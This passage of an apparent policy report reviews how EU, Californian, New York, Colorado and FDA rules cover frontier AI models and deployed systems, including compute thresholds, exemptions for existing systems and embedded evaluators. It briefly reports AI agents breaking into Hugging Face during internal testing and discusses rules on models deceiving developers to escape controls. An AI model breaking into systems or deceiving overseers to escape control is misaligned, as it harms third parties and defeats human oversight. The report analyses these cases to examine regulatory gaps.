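It therefore seems justified to delay releasing a model that poses a serious and specific biological danger, even by only months, provided that governments use the time to introduce screening and build stockpiles. If nobody uses the time, the delay still postpones attacks, but people are just as vulnerable when it ends.

### Which risks the interval helps with

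Preparation time is most useful when a few organisations can fix a weakness for everyone. Browser makers and cloud companies can find flaws in their own code and send out repairs automatically, so even four months can remove a large share of the danger. Extra time is less useful for open-source projects with few maintainers, and for hospitals or power companies that have to test an update before interrupting a service to install it. More money and staff may help these groups more than another month would.

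The lag also helps with some defences against fraud and biological attacks, if someone has already planned them. A bank can add a second check on large transfers within months, but a government that first has to pass a law, choose a supplier and build a factory probably can't finish in time.

The lag doesn't protect anyone from what a model does while its developer is testing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone outside the company had the research model, so only the developer's precautions could have prevented the break-in. Toner also excludes loss of control over AI from her argument, because humans have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

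A lag before rivals catch up also does little to help when the original developer itself gives a harmful product to hundreds of millions of people. If a chatbot encourages delusions, the harm can start on the day of release. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier systems in stages, which would give defenders time to respond in such cases. A developer could give a new chatbot to 1% of users and look for harm before giving it to the rest, though very rare harms might not show up in a group that small.

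## Which point in the spread of AI the rules cover

Developers can choose whether to release a model in stages, but other precautions are legal duties, and most of the recent ones fall on the few companies that train the largest models. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have such rules in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's main duties for banks, employers and others that use AI to make decisions about people don't start until December 2027. In medicine and some other fields, older laws already cover some of the AI systems in use.

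### Rules for the largest models

The EU, California and New York decide which AI models to regulate based on the number of operations used in training. A developer knows this number before testing shows what the model can do.

The EU's AI Act has two levels of rules for general-purpose AI models. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Its developer has to document the model, inform companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer then also has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report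 serious incidents.

The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the office gained powers on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra ones about systemic-risk models.

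California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) sets out the law's main duties. All developers of these models have to publish a report before offering a new one to others, and they have to report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

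Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* gives the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while California usually allows 15 days. Large developers also have to register by 1 January, and on 17 November the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

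These laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) notes now include one in Illinois, mostly require developers to disclose what they do and let them decide which risks are acceptable. The paper calls this the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Martino Lena objects that developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, which would make the choices visible without telling developers how to make them. The list would help an assessor compare two developers' reports, which is hard when each has picked its own tests.

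### Models used only inside the developer

OpenAI's July 2026 incident involved a research model the company never intended to release, so the incident is a useful test of how early these rules apply.

California's public report comes too late for such a model, because a developer has to publish it only before offering the model to others. But large developers also have to send the state summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so what the state learns depends on what the developer assesses. Developers must also report critical incidents, but SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as one only if it causes death or injury, and the July break-in apparently caused neither. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls,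 but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the break-in met neither definition.

New York will require large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). Using a model to write a company's code every day would presumably count as extensive use, but only testing it might not, even if the test involves hundreds of agents. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write detailed rules and could settle this question.

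The EU's position is less clear. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer can avoid the duties for a model it builds into its own products if the model serves purely internal processes, isn't essential to anything the company provides to others and doesn't affect anyone's rights. Systemic-risk models don't get this exemption, and the Act's explanatory recital 97, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says they should always be subject to the relevant duties. The recital also excludes models that a developer uses solely for research, development and prototyping before putting them on the market.

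Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a frontier model falls under the Act once its developer has built it into an internal system and given it the permissions it needs to work. On this reading, the research exemption covers only activity before any deployment, internal or external. Apollo acknowledges some remaining uncertainty in its summary of the argument in *All Governances Papers*.

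Apollo's reading fits the Act's purpose, since a model with access to a company's computers can do damage whether or not it has customers. But that reading probably wouldn't cover the July model, because OpenAI was testing what the model could do. European law may therefore offer the least protection during the most dangerous period. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale, so the EU has a stronger claim to oversee it.

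### What happens to a fixed compute threshold

A compute threshold is easy to apply, but what it means changes as training becomes more efficient. If the number of operations needed for an ability halves every *h* months, one that takes *C* operations today will slip below a threshold of *T* operations after:

t = h × log₂(C/T)

Researchers found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months. If the same rate held for a dangerous ability that first appeared in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a new model could have that ability and stay below the American threshold after 21 months, and below the EU's after 51.

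This may already have happened with general ability. Kimi K2.5 almost matched GPT-5 on the ECI, but Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with less than 10²⁵ operations and GPT-5 with roughly 6 × 10²⁵. If the estimates are right, the AI Act presumes systemic risk in GPT-5 but not in Kimi K2.5, and neither counts as a frontier model in California or New York. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, so the comparison illustrates a risk of regulating by training compute but doesn't establish OpenAI's legal duties.

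More models also pass the threshold each year as training budgets grow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 2023 threshold. Many of these will be well behind the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore make regulators examine ordinary models trained with a lot of compute and miss more capable ones trained with less.

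Regulators could lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, which would keep it tied to the same level of ability. But they would have to supervise more developers every year, which is the problem Toner sees with trying to stop an ability from spreading. They could instead raise the threshold to keep pace with the leading developers, and stop covering abilities that once seemed to need supervision. The better choice depends on whether the harm requires a fixed level of ability or a lead over everyone else. The European Commission can change the EU threshold, and it can designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk because of the model's abilities. Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

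California's legislators warned in the law's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

Open-weight models create a further gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safety training takes far less, so people who do it will usually stay outside these rules.

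### EU duties for systems in use

The AI Act regulates deployed systems by purpose. It classes a system as high-risk, regardless of how capable it is, if it does certain jobs, such as assessing whether people can repay a loan, choosing job applicants or acting as a safety component in some regulated products.

The seller has to manage the system's risks, check its data, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer, such as a bank, has to follow the seller's instructions, put trained people with enough authority in charge of oversight, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties are close to the controls that each deployer would otherwise have to choose for itself.

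Companies were supposed to meet most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the frontier keeps rising at 14 ECI points a year, it will gain about 19 points during the 16-month delay for lending and hiring.

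The official reason is that standards and national authorities weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding duty, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly bought Brussels time. Someone who wants stricter rules could also object that the amendments mainly bought time. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, so the duties will have taken more than six years to reach a bank, not counting the time the bank needs to put them into practice.

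Once the duties apply, sellers also have to monitor how their high-risk systems perform after sale. The Commission had planned to require a standard template for their monitoring plans, but it will now publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start. Sellers will be able to fit their plans to their own products, but if each seller measures different things, researchers will struggle to combine the results into an estimate of how well safeguards work.

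Since 2025, almost every organisation that uses AI at work has had to attend to its staff's "AI literacy", or understanding of the systems they use. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so deployers now have to take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. A bank could probably comply by offering a short course, even if its staff review loan refusals no more carefully afterwards.

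### Systems already on the market

The EU's rules for existing systems vary widely by type of system. The table summarises the Omnibus and the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

| Existing system or model | When it has to comply |
|---|---|
| Any system used for a prohibited practice | As soon as the ban applies, whatever the system's age |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video, on the market before 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for the duty to mark their output as artificial |
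| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of certain large EU databases, on the market before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems on the market before the high-risk duties apply | Only after a significant change in design |

GPT-4o is one of the older general-purpose models, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to meet the AI Act's duties for it, more than three years after its release.

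The exemption in the last row has no end date, and it covers future sales as well as copies already in use. The Omnibus explains that a seller who lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model without the new duties, as long as the design stays the same.

Suppose a company sells software that scores loan applicants. One bank starts using it in November 2027, a month before the duties apply. In 2029 the company sells the same version to 200 more banks. Neither the company nor any of the 201 banks has to meet the high-risk duties for that software. If each bank scores 10,000 applicants a year, about two million people a year are judged by a system outside these duties. A competitor that first sells similar software in January 2028 has to meet all of them. (Both companies still have to obey other laws, such as those on data protection and consumer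 credit.)

Suppose the first company's software contains an open-weight model from 2027. At the current pace, that model will be about 56 ECI points behind the frontier by late 2031. Replacing it with a better one could count as a significant change in design, which would require the company to bring the software into full compliance, so the company has a financial reason to keep the old model.

The exemption may end sooner for software that relies on a closed model. When the model's developer retires it, the seller has to switch to another, and that change may make the duties apply. Software built on formulas or downloaded models doesn't require this switch, so the exemption is likely to last longest for the systems that fall furthest behind, although nobody has measured how many it will cover. Some of the oldest systems may never come under the Act, because the Commission's guidelines exclude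 certain simple statistical methods from the Act's definition of AI.

There is a reasonable case for some exemption. Hospitals and lenders bought their systems under the old rules, and forcing everyone to revalidate at once could overwhelm the assessors. That argument is much stronger for copies already installed than for copies sold two years later. A fixed end date, like the one for public authorities, would give companies time to adapt without letting unchanged systems stay exempt indefinitely.

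### Colorado and the FDA

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, in 2024. As passed, it covered decisions about such things as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required deployers to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year, tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision, and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 and continued to rework it, so the duties now in force may differ.

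The 2024 version shows how hard it is to cover ordinary deployers. It exempted many organisations with fewer than 50 employees from the programme and the impact assessments. Most American firms are that small, but most people work for larger ones, so a law with this exemption could still cover the systems that affect most workers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software sold to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device, whether it uses a language model or an old formula. The maker of a riskier device needs the FDA's permission before selling it. The maker must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which gives it a reason to keep an old version, much as the EU exemption does. Since 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without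 a new application, so a sepsis tool could improve while remaining under FDA supervision.

Makers of medical devices have to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and hospitals also have reporting duties. These reports can reveal a faulty product, but they contain little information about whether a nurse considers each alert or clicks past it. The rules also don't cover some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can check the basis for its advice. They usually don't cover a general chatbot either, because its developer doesn't sell it as a medical tool, even if many doctors use it as one.

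### Evaluators inside the developers

Voluntary agreements now cover some of the period before release. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

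These evaluators can see what a developer's agents do before outsiders have the model, which nobody can do from a published report. But a developer can refuse such an agreement, or sign it and later withdraw. In Europe, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena, and the European AI Office has opened a questionnaire for a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models.

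Regulators may also learn things that they can't make public. Incident reports to New York will be confidential. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through a secure system that financial regulators already use. That would help officials compare near misses at different developers, but independent researchers would still need published totals to estimate how often such incidents occur.

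### What each rule covers and misses

JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that New York's law doesn't regulate deployers as a class. Neither do the other rules for frontier models. As the last column of the table shows, these rules will reveal little about the safeguards ordinary deployers use.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Stage covered | Who has to act | What it misses | What it reveals about deployers' safeguards |
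|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models, in force | Release, and arguably internal use | Developers | Systemic risks from models below 10²⁵ operations, unless the Commission designates them | Very little, beyond complaints from companies that build on the models |
| California's SB 53, in force | Internal use and release | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Models below 10²⁶ operations, and most losses of control that injure nobody | Nothing |
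| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Extensive internal use and release | Large frontier developers | Models below 10²⁶ operations, and possibly models still in testing | Nothing |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Consequential decisions | Sellers and deployers | Unchanged systems first sold before those dates, except those for public authorities | Logs and incident reports, if authorities collect and publish the results |
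| Colorado's SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | Consequential decisions | Developers and deployers | Many organisations with fewer than 50 employees | Impact assessments, which the attorney general could request |
| FDA rules for medical devices, in force | Consequential decisions in medicine | Device makers, with some duties for hospitals | General chatbots and some software that advises clinicians | Injuries and malfunctions, but not how carefully staff check the output |
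| Embedded evaluators, voluntary | Before release | Developers that agree | Every other developer, and whatever falls outside the agreed scope | Nothing |
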